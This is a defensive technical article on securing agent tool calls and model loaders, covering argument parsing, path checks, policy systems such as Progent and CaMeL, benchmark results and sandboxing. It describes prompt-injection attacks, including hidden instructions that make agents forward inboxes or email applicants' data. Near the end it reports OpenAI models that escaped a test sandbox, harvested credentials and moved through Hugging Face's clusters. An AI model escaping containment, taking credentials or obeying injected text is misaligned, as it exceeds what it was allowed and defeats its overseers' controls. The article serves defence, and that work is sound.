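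GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) describes the attacker as any authenticated user who can get the model to pass code as an argument. This is easy to do, since a user can ask the model to repeat some text. Callers usually send the tool definitions with the request, so an attacker could probably leave out the argument's type on purpose. Checks in the application would not have helped, because the code ran on the model server before the application received the call.

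A parser should never evaluate its input. If it doesn't know an argument's type, it can keep the text as a string or reject the call. Python's `ast.literal_eval` is safer than `eval` because it accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. Very large or deeply nested input can still crash it.

Even a harmless parser can cause trouble if it disagrees with another one, as JSON parsers do about duplicate names. If a call contains `path` twice, a checker that keeps the first entry may approve a sales report while a tool that keeps the last opens the payroll file. A few lines make Python's JSON parser refuse such a call:

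```
def no_duplicates(pairs):
    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("duplicate name")
    return dict(pairs)

call = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_duplicates)
```

The checker should then pass on the values it parsed, not the original text, so no other program has to parse the text again.

Numbers can also change between programs. JavaScript stores ordinary numbers with 53 bits of precision, so it reads the account number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. A JavaScript tool would then send the payment to a different account from the one a Python checker approved. Sending identifiers as strings avoids this. Python's JSON parser also accepts NaN, which standard JSON forbids, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A rule that rejects payments greater than 100 would therefore accept a payment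 of NaN.

### Validating again on the receiving side

The tool's own program should validate the arguments again, because the model server may have enforced only part of the schema or none of it. The program should use its own copy of the schema, not one that came with the call.

Two features of JSON Schema often surprise developers. It permits extra fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false`, so a call could include an option that the developer never meant the model to use. Its text patterns also match anywhere in a string. For example, the pattern `alice@example\.com` accepts `alice@example.com.attacker.net`. To require a full match, the developer has to add `^` at the start of the pattern and `$` at the end.

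### Finding out which file a path means

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools. Anthropic's MCP filesystem server lets a model read and write files in directories the user has approved. The server tested whether a requested path began with the name of an approved directory. In an example from Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability*, the user had approved `/private/tmp/allow_dir`. A request for `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a different directory, passed because it begins with the same characters. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate with finding the flaw.

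Beber also found that the server mishandled symbolic links, files that redirect to another location. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) explains that a link inside an approved directory could lead to files outside it. According to Cyber Security News, this let an attacker access the whole file system and run code through Launch Agents, the files that tell a Mac which programs to start automatically. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws in July 2025.

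A correct check follows all links and removes all double dots, then compares whole directory names instead of characters:

```
root   = Path("/srv/reports").resolve()
target = (root / path).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(root): refuse the call
```

In the example, `resolve` turns the path into `/srv/reports_private/pay.csv`. The last line compares `reports` with `reports_private`, finds that they differ, and refuses the call.

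The program should open `target`, not the original path. Even then, after the check but before the file is opened, another process could replace a directory with a link. This gap affected Diffusers. On Linux, the `openat2` system call closes it by having the kernel enforce the directory limit while opening the file.

Other arguments need a standard form too. A program should extract the host from a web address with a proper URL parser before comparing it with an allowlist, and it should convert amounts of money to one currency and unit before testing a spending limit. Limits should also cover totals, because a model using a tool that refuses payments over $100 could still make a thousand payments of $99.

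### When a permitted command does something else

Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands, and an allowlist of command names gives little protection there. For example, the Unix program `find` searches for files, but it also has options that delete each file it finds or start another program. A semicolon separates commands in a shell, so a rule that checks only the first word can miss the second command.

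The safest remedy is to replace the shell with narrower tools. For example, a tool that searches for reports can run a command the developer wrote and take only a year and a month from the model. If the agent needs a general program, the tool should start it directly with a list of arguments, without a shell, and accept only options on an allowlist. Many programs treat `--` as the end of the options, so placing it before the file names stops a name that starts with a dash from being read as an option.

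Some programs also take instructions from files. Git, for example, can run programs named in a repository's settings, so a harmless-looking Git command may be dangerous in a repository that an attacker prepared. Inspecting the command's arguments cannot detect this, which is one reason to isolate the tool as well.

### Rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system in which each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, for example when the recipient of a message is `alice`. Ordinary code checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with its task.

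Fixed rules rarely suit every task, so Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request and update it as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says.

| What the agent has learned | Proposed change to the policy | Progent's response |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Initial policy |
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting | Expansion, needs approval |
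| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Allow posts only to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| A recent email contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email, if the instruction fools the model | Expansion, needs approval |

Progent uses a solver to tell expansions from narrowings. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

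A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If one exists, the change is an expansion, even if P′ allows fewer calls overall. For instance, replacing `alice` with the attacker's name leaves the number of recipients the same but permits a new call.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark also used to test malicious chat templates. The task-completion figures come from Singh and Srinivasa's summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

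| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% | 79.4% | 54.0% |
| Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% |

On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

These results provide little evidence about the solver's effectiveness because the researchers simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's verdict never blocked anything. The protection came from the policies that the language model wrote, and its initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5 percent. When people reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed that reviewers had strong security awareness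 and would never approve unrestricted payments or add an attacker's address to a list of recipients.

Shi and colleagues prove that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval. The proof doesn't cover an initial policy that is too generous, or attacks that need only permitted calls. The researchers left two attacks that need only permitted calls out of their tests. In both, planted text steers the agent to another hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily.

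### Tracking where each value came from

Progent's rules depend on what an argument contains. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also takes account of where it came from. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. If the user asks for a summary of the March report by email to Dana, the program might be:

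```
report  = read_file("/srv/reports/2026/march.txt")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this", report)
send_email("dana@example.com", summary)
```

An instruction hidden in the report can change the summary, but it can't add a call to the program. CaMeL's interpreter also labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The path and Dana's address come from the user, while `summary` carries the report's label. Before sending the email, the interpreter can check whether Dana may read the report. If the address had come from the report, a policy could refuse the call.

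Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much separate planning achieves without policies on the labels. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran each model on 949 attacked tasks in each configuration.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
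| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Two older models account for nearly all the improvement. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since other tests have found successful attacks on every frontier model.

The few attacks that still worked all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, an orchestrating agent fetched job applications from a database and asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator correctly treated the applications as untrusted, but it pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' solution passes untrusted values separately from the written request,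 and no attack succeeded when they tested it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in the labels themselves. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value, but a program can also reveal a secret by not assigning one:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and the last assignment never runs. `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, although its value reveals something about the secret balance. The program could then use `rich` to decide whether to email a stranger. The fix is to label as secret every variable that either branch could have changed, or to use a system proven to have no such leak, like the one Garby and colleagues built.

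They also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, to find out what its policies cost.

| CaMeL on the banking tasks | GPT-5.2: tasks completed | GPT-5.2: attacks that succeeded | MiMo-v2.5: tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

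Turning the policies on nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped the 1 percent or less of attacks that had still succeeded without them. The loss of completed tasks seems to outweigh the added security on this benchmark, but its attacks were not designed to exploit the data flows that the policies guard. The sample is also small, so each completion rate has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. CaMeL's own paper reports a much smaller drop, from 84 percent of AgentDojo tasks solved without CaMeL to 77 percent with it, but that result covers all four task suites and uses other models.

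Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 of the 48 tasks with GPT-5.2 while tracking values throughout. This is possible because the plan can specify, before the agent reads anything untrusted, which untrusted values to accept. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can't determine whether to allow such a payment because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

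*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a different design that may reduce the overhead of tracking. TACIT checks the agent's code with a programming language's type system and doesn't need two models. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL.

### What a solver can prove about a policy

Companies often need fixed rules that apply to every task. Cedar is a policy language from Amazon Web Services, which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed so that a solver can analyse any policy written in it. Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. These two rules could govern the file-reading tool:

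```
permit(principal, action == Action::"read_file", resource)
when { resource in Folder::"reports" };

forbid(principal, action, resource)
when { resource.confidential };
```

If a file has no `confidential` attribute, the second rule causes an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores rules that cause errors. The `permit` rule then lets the agent read the file. Cedar's validator can catch this problem before deployment if the developer provides a schema that marks the attribute as optional.

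A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In Cutler and colleagues' example, an application lets every user create task lists and view their own, and a separate rule forbids interns from creating lists. After someone merges the two rules into one, the solver finds a request that the old version allows and the new one denies, in which an intern named Aaron tries to view his own lists. Translating and solving such a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

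To prove that a policy is safe, the developer asks the solver for a counterexample. Suppose that an agent may upload data only to the company's reporting service:

allowed(request) = the tool is `http_post` and the destination is `reports`

The developer wants to know whether any data can go elsewhere, so the solver looks for a request for which

allowed(request) and the destination is not `reports`

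The property holds for every possible request, because a request that violated it would need a destination that is both `reports` and something else. But the rule doesn't mention the content of the upload, so a request that sends a password to the reporting service also satisfies the property, and the proof doesn't keep the password secret.

Singh and Srinivasa demonstrated this failure with a real agent and summarized the problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization." The agent ran in a sandbox without network access, and a program outside the sandbox delivered any request addressed to an approved destination. A planted instruction made the agent add a secret to a status report, and the program delivered the report because its destination was approved.

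Checking the content was difficult. The researchers first blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file, but two attacks got past this by sending the secret value without the name in front of it. In a further test, allowing only one exact text stopped both attacks but also blocked two legitimate reports with slightly different formatting. Ignoring these formatting differences let the legitimate reports through and still blocked the attacks. The experiment used one small local model, and the last two tests had only 12 and 4 runs, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

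Some rules depend on earlier calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026) supports rules such as letting an agent change a record only after reading it, or only once even if it retries after an unclear response. It checks its proofs when a developer builds the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for a new proof on each call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of messages, calls and results so a rule can refer to anything that led to the current call.

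Someone still has to translate the company's intentions into rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a language model write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and company documents, then checks that the policies have valid syntax, fit the schema and don't contradict one another. A policy can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the document, so the system reviews the meaning separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticizes most existing systems for leaving the translation to a language model without validating the result.

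### Strict rules and tired reviewers

Rules that work well on short, predictable tasks can make an agent much less useful on other tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduces 60 longer tasks that all require replanning and include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent because it commits to a plan at the start. Progent also did much worse, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for more than 30 tools.

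Strict rules hold up better against determined attackers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite attacks, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. Five defences had stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but only Progent also stopped nearly all of the rewritten ones. PIGuard, a classifier for detecting malicious text, had stopped every fixed attack but missed 28 percent of the rewritten ones.

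Attacks worked best when the user's request left the action open, as in "do what this email says". Such requests give a policy little to enforce. Users can make the agent safer, without any added software, by naming the action and the recipient.

Developers often have a person approve anything the rules don't cover. This works only if the requests are rare. In the Progent tests, 6 percent of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, if an agent makes ten updates per task and a team runs 200 tasks a day, someone has to review 120 requests daily. If one request in a thousand is hostile, the reviewer sees one about every eight days. By then they have approved roughly a thousand harmless requests and may well have stopped reading them closely.

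A company can reduce the number of approval requests by automatically allowing harmless reads and refusing anything that no task should need. A person then only needs to review actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside the company. The request should show values in their standard form, so that the reviewer sees `/srv/reports_private/pay.csv` rather than an equivalent path that begins with `/srv/reports/`. For uploads and emails, the reviewer also needs to see the content. The program should then run exactly the call that the reviewer approved, and ask again if the model changes any argument.

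## Isolating the loader and the tools

A file can pass every check and still exploit an unknown flaw in the loader, and a tool call that a person approved can start a program with a bug. Isolation limits the damage in both cases by running the loader or tool in a sandbox where it can read only its own input, write only its own output, and contact only the machines it needs.

### What an attacker has to cross

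On Linux, a program reaches files, devices and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who takes over a loader can make any system call the loader could make. Isolation methods differ mainly in which calls they allow and which software handles them.

The simplest method is to run the loader as a separate process, under a user account with few rights and a seccomp filter. Seccomp is a Linux feature that can limit a process to an allowlist of system calls. A program that only converts one file into another doesn't need to open network connections or start other programs, so the filter can block both. To get around the filter, an attacker then needs a flaw in the kernel code that handles one of the permitted calls. A seccomp filter can check a call's numeric arguments, but it can't follow a pointer to read a file's name,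 so another mechanism has to restrict which paths the loader can access.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other processes. It looks like a separate machine, but all the containers on a host share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, warns that containers are "not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, where several customers share hardware.

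gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts its own program between the container and the kernel. This program, the sentry, answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker has to take over the sentry, then find a kernel flaw within reach of the sentry's own seccomp filter. In gVisor's *GPU Support*, the developers give the example of CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in the Linux kernel. A program inside gVisor never reaches the faulty code because the sentry has its own version of the feature, and the filter blocks the calls that a compromised sentry would need.

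A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only that machine. To escape, they need a flaw in the host's virtualization code or in the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the virtual disks and network cards. Firecracker, a monitor developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), leaves out unnecessary devices to give attackers less code to target. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside small virtual machines and can use Firecracker as its monitor.

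Firecracker also has a companion program, the jailer, which restricts the monitor in case someone escapes from the virtual machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer that could let someone use a symbolic link to overwrite a file on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the monitor's code for virtual devices. Under further conditions, it might have let someone with root (administrator) rights inside the virtual machine run code on the host. A loader should therefore run without root rights even inside a virtual machine.

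A WebAssembly program can't make system calls itself. It can call only the outside functions that the host passes to it, and the engine's checks keep it inside its own memory. To escape, an attacker needs a bug in the engine or in one of the host's functions. WebAssembly suits a small parser or plug-in better than a model loader, because PyTorch doesn't readily run in it and an ordinary 32-bit module can address only 4 GiB of memory.

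### What each method costs

Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that a Firecracker virtual machine starts running its application in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB to the memory used by the guest's kernel and programs. gVisor's developers say in *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* that it has "process-like startup latency" because the sentry has no virtual hardware to initialize.

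gVisor's cost comes later, when the program makes system calls. Young, Zhu and colleagues found in 2019 that simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening files could take 216 times as long. The developers have since rebuilt gVisor's file handling, so the second figure is probably out of date. A loader that opens one large file would barely notice either delay, but a tool that searches thousands of small files might.

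Jangda, Powers and colleagues found in 2019 that a set of standard programs ran 45 to 55 percent slower on average in WebAssembly than as native code, depending on the browser. The start-up times in the table for processes, containers, Kata and WebAssembly are rough because they depend on the hardware and the size of the software image.

| Method | Where the attacker needs a flaw | Start-up | Running cost | Graphics processors |
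|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with a seccomp filter | Host kernel, through a permitted call | About a millisecond | Almost none | Through the host's driver |
| Container | Host kernel or container software | Tenths of a second | Almost none | Through the host's driver |
| gVisor | The sentry, then the host kernel | Close to a process, by its developers' account | High for programs that make many system calls | Selected NVIDIA models, through the host's driver |
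| Firecracker | Monitor or the host's virtualization code | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MB, plus the guest's kernel | None in its usual set of devices |
| Kata | The same | Often around a second | Memory for a complete guest system | Can give a whole device to one machine |
| WebAssembly | Engine or a function from the host | Under a millisecond once compiled | About 50 percent more time | No direct access to NVIDIA's software |

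A virtual machine's start-up time hardly matters when loading a model. Reading a 14 GB file at 500 MB per second takes 28 seconds, and starting a Firecracker virtual machine adds less than half a percent to that. But an agent that starts a new machine for each of 200 short tool calls would wait up to 25 seconds in total. Using one machine for the whole task avoids most of the wait, but it lets an early call interfere with later ones.

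### Why graphics processors weaken the boundary

A program that uses a graphics processor (GPU) needs the GPU's driver, part of which runs inside the kernel with full privileges. In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Markettos, Napierała and colleagues (2025) attribute a "seemingly endless tide" of flaws in GPU drivers to the drivers' size and complexity, and propose moving the low-level driver out of the kernel. Until vendors do something like that, a sandbox that shares the host's driver exposes a large, error-prone part of the host kernel to attackers.

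gVisor handles this with a proxy. The sentry copies a program's request to the GPU and forwards it to NVIDIA's driver on the host, provided that the request is on an allowlist. The developers built the list by running many ordinary GPU programs and keeping the requests they needed. By default, gVisor also leaves out the driver's graphics and video functions. It can therefore block an attack on an unlisted feature, but a flaw in a listed one is as dangerous inside gVisor as outside it. gVisor does not check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly either.

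gVisor's developers acknowledge that it is "much less effective" against flaws in the GPU driver and tell users to keep the driver up to date. NVIDIA (2026) is less cautious about OpenShell, its own sandbox for agents. It states that OpenShell can expose a GPU inside a container without relaxing any other layer, and that the agent can't escalate its privileges. The other layers may well stay in place, but a flaw in the host's driver could let an attacker bypass them all.

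The software that connects a container to the GPU is another weak point. Most providers use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs small, highly privileged programs called hooks on the host while a container is starting. One hook accepted settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could use them to run code as root on the host before any program in the container had started (CVE-2025-23266). The flaw has a severity of 9.0 out of 10, and NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results.

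Researchers at Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin in July. Versions up to 1.17.7 were vulnerable, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. Users who could not upgrade could turn the hook off. gVisor would probably not have helped on a host that used the toolkit, because the hook runs outside the sandbox.

The toolkit has had another serious flaw since then. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a gap between check and use in versions up to 1.19.0 that could also let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges. It is harder to exploit and has a preliminary severity of 8.5. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, and Red Hat offers no workaround for people who can't upgrade.

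A stronger arrangement gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* explains how the host detaches the GPU from NVIDIA's driver and binds it to a generic driver that passes it to the guest. The guest then runs NVIDIA's driver in its own kernel, so a flaw in that driver compromises only the guest. If the container toolkit is also inside the guest, the damage from a faulty hook stays there too.

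Monitoring services on the host have to release the GPU before passthrough begins, and nobody else can use it until passthrough ends. The host also depends on hardware that limits which memory the GPU can reach. It should reset the GPU before the next user gets it, because data may remain in the GPU's memory. Converting a model doesn't require passthrough, since a computer can do it without a GPU.

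### Converting one pickle in a disposable machine

Suppose a publisher offers a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, only as a 14 GB pickle that PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects. A user who needs the model can open the pickle once in a virtual machine, save the weights as a safetensors file, copy that file out and destroy the machine.

1. **Prepare the input.** The user downloads the pickle at an exact revision, records its hash and puts it on a virtual disk that the monitor attaches as read-only.
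2. **Create a new machine** from a clean image with Python, PyTorch, safetensors and any library the model needs. It gets no network card, GPU, shared folder, password or access token. It does get a blank output disk of 15 GB.
3. **Set limits from outside.** The conversion may hold two or three copies of the weights in memory at once, so 48 GB is a reasonable cap. Ten minutes is a generous time limit.
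4. **Load and convert** the file as a user without root rights:

```
state = torch.load("/input/model.bin", map_location="cpu", weights_only=False)
tensors = {name: t.clone().contiguous() for name, t in state.items()}
save_file(tensors, "/work/model.safetensors")
```

5. **Copy the result** to the output disk as plain bytes, with the file's length in the first 8 bytes.
6. **Stop the machine** and delete its system disk.
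7. **Extract and check the file outside.** A low-privilege process reads the length, confirms that this many bytes fit on the output disk, copies exactly that number and runs the safetensors checks on them.

The `weights_only=False` setting is acceptable here only because the machine contains nothing worth stealing. The script assumes the pickle holds a simple table of tensors, so a checkpoint with other contents needs an extra line to extract the tensors.

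The unusual output disk in step 5 protects the host. If the virtual machine put an ordinary file system on the disk, the host's kernel would have to parse it, and an attacker who controlled the machine could deliberately corrupt it. Instead, the host reads a length and a run of bytes, which takes very little code. The only complicated thing left for the host to parse is the safetensors header, and the safetensors loader was designed for untrusted files.

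The checker should also compare the tensors' names, types and shapes with those the architecture requires, and look for infinities and NaN values. If any check fails, the user should delete the output rather than try to repair it.

### Why the converted weights are still suspect

A pickle's code runs in the same process as the script, before the script saves anything. It can change the tensors, replace the function that saves them, or write a different model to the output disk. The virtual machine protects the host from that code, but it can't protect the output, because the machine must be able to write to the output disk. A valid safetensors file may therefore hold different numbers from the ones in the download.

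A program outside the machine can partly check whether the conversion changed the model. Most current PyTorch checkpoints are ZIP archives that store the tensor bytes in separate entries beside the pickle, so the program can read those bytes without running the pickle and compare them with the bytes in the converted file. A match shows that the conversion didn't alter the numbers, although two tensors of the same size could still have swapped names. Tensors that share storage or use an unusual memory layout take more work to compare.

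If a machine converts only one file, a malicious publisher gains little by altering the weights during conversion, because the publisher could have put a backdoor in the original weights. The danger is much greater when a machine converts files from several people, because code in one person's pickle can then change the next person's model.

Hugging Face ran a public service that converted pickle models to safetensors. In February 2024, HiddenLayer reported that a malicious pickle could run code inside the service and tamper with other submitted models. An attacker could also obtain the access token of the service's official bot, which proposed converted files to repositories across the Hub. With that token, the attacker could propose altered weights to any repository under the bot's name, which maintainers were used to seeing.

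Accepting such a proposal would have affected most of the repository's users, because Transformers loads safetensors files in preference to other formats. The format worked as intended, but the service ran strangers' code where it could reach other people's models and a powerful token. Using a new machine for each file keeps that code away from other people's models. To protect the token, a separate program that never opens a pickle should hold it, check the file and then publish the file.

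### What the Hugging Face workers could reach

In July 2026, an intruder entered Hugging Face through another service that opens uploaded files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a worker machine that processes datasets, through a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset and through a template in the dataset's configuration. From the worker, the intruder took control of the underlying host, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

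Hugging Face did not know at first who was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped an isolated test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations. It also reports a third flaw, in the handling of HDF5 files, which exposed credentials held by production workers.

Each of these flaws has a counterpart in software that loads model files, including Keras, Transformers and llama-cpp-python, and developers will no doubt introduce more. The workers' privileges allowed one successful upload to become a much larger intrusion. According to OpenAI, access grew within about a day from one worker to administrator-level or host-level control in several clusters. The credentials taken from workers in four regions covered databases, internal messaging, code repositories and cloud services.

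A worker that prepares one dataset for display needs to read that dataset and write the result, but it doesn't need a key to the code repository. If the workers had held no such credentials, the HDF5 flaw would have exposed far less. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the same point, and attributes most of the attack's later progress to exposed service credentials.

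Hugging Face closed the routes the dataset had used to run code, rebuilt the compromised hosts, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also added stricter rules for what its clusters will run. These rules could limit the next intrusion, which may well use a different flaw, but the disclosure doesn't describe them. It also omits what separated a worker from its host, so it is unclear whether a virtual machine around each worker would have added a layer of isolation or replaced one that failed.

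The confirmed damage was small compared with the access the intruders had. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the customer content accessed was limited to five datasets, apparently all related to the tests that the models were trying to solve. The damage was probably limited more by what the intruders wanted than by the clusters' restrictions. Someone who wanted to alter popular models could have used the same credentials to try.

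### The same limits for tools

A tool that an agent calls needs the same treatment as a loader, since it also acts on input from strangers. Suppose that an agent has a tool for searching the reports in `/srv/reports`. The command below runs it in a container with gVisor:

```
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network=none --read-only \
  --user=65534 --cap-drop=ALL --memory=512m --pids-limit=64 \
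  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/reports,dst=/srv/reports,readonly \
  report-tools search 2026 03
```

The tool has no network access or special privileges, and it can read the reports but not change them. The container has no payroll directory, so the tool cannot open a path such as `/srv/reports_private/pay.csv` even if the path check has a bug. The policy check is still necessary because the tool can read every file in `/srv/reports`.

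**Network access.** A tool that needs the network should go through a proxy outside the sandbox that allows only listed destinations. The proxy should look up each destination's IP address itself and reject internal addresses, because many cloud machines have an internal address that returns temporary credentials to any program that requests them.

A permitted destination can defeat a sandbox's isolation if it has wider access than the sandbox, as happened at OpenAI. Its test environments had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, and the models used that service to reach the internet. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service and tightened its access controls, but the models regained internet access through it on the same day, 8 July. Anyone listing permitted destinations therefore needs to check what each one can contact.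 A package service for untrusted code could hold a fixed set of packages, downloaded in advance, and have no outside connection.

OpenAI has since adopted the broader rule that compromising one workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also plans more isolated sandboxes for software that only processes model output but could be compromised by it, which would include tool-call parsers.

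**Credentials.** Passwords and tokens are safest outside the sandbox. The proxy can add them to an approved request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the tool never sees them and can't send them anywhere. Limiting a tool to approved destinations doesn't give the same protection, because those destinations can still receive a stolen secret, as Singh and Srinivasa's experiment showed.

If the tool must hold a token, the token should permit one kind of action on one resource and expire soon. A 15-minute token gives a thief far less time than a 90-day token, but software can do a lot in 15 minutes. An attacker who still controls the tool may also be able to request a new token. Narrow permissions therefore matter more than a short lifetime. Destroying the sandbox after each task stops the attacker from renewing the token.

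**Time and memory.** The command above caps memory at 512 MB and the number of processes at 64, but it sets no time limit. The program that starts the container should stop it after, say, ten seconds, because code inside the container could tamper with a timer running there. The program should also limit how much output it reads, because a tool that prints endlessly could exhaust the program's memory.

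Each of these caps applies to one call. Fifty calls running at once could use 25.6 GB in total without any call exceeding its cap, so the server also needs to limit how many calls each user can run at the same time.
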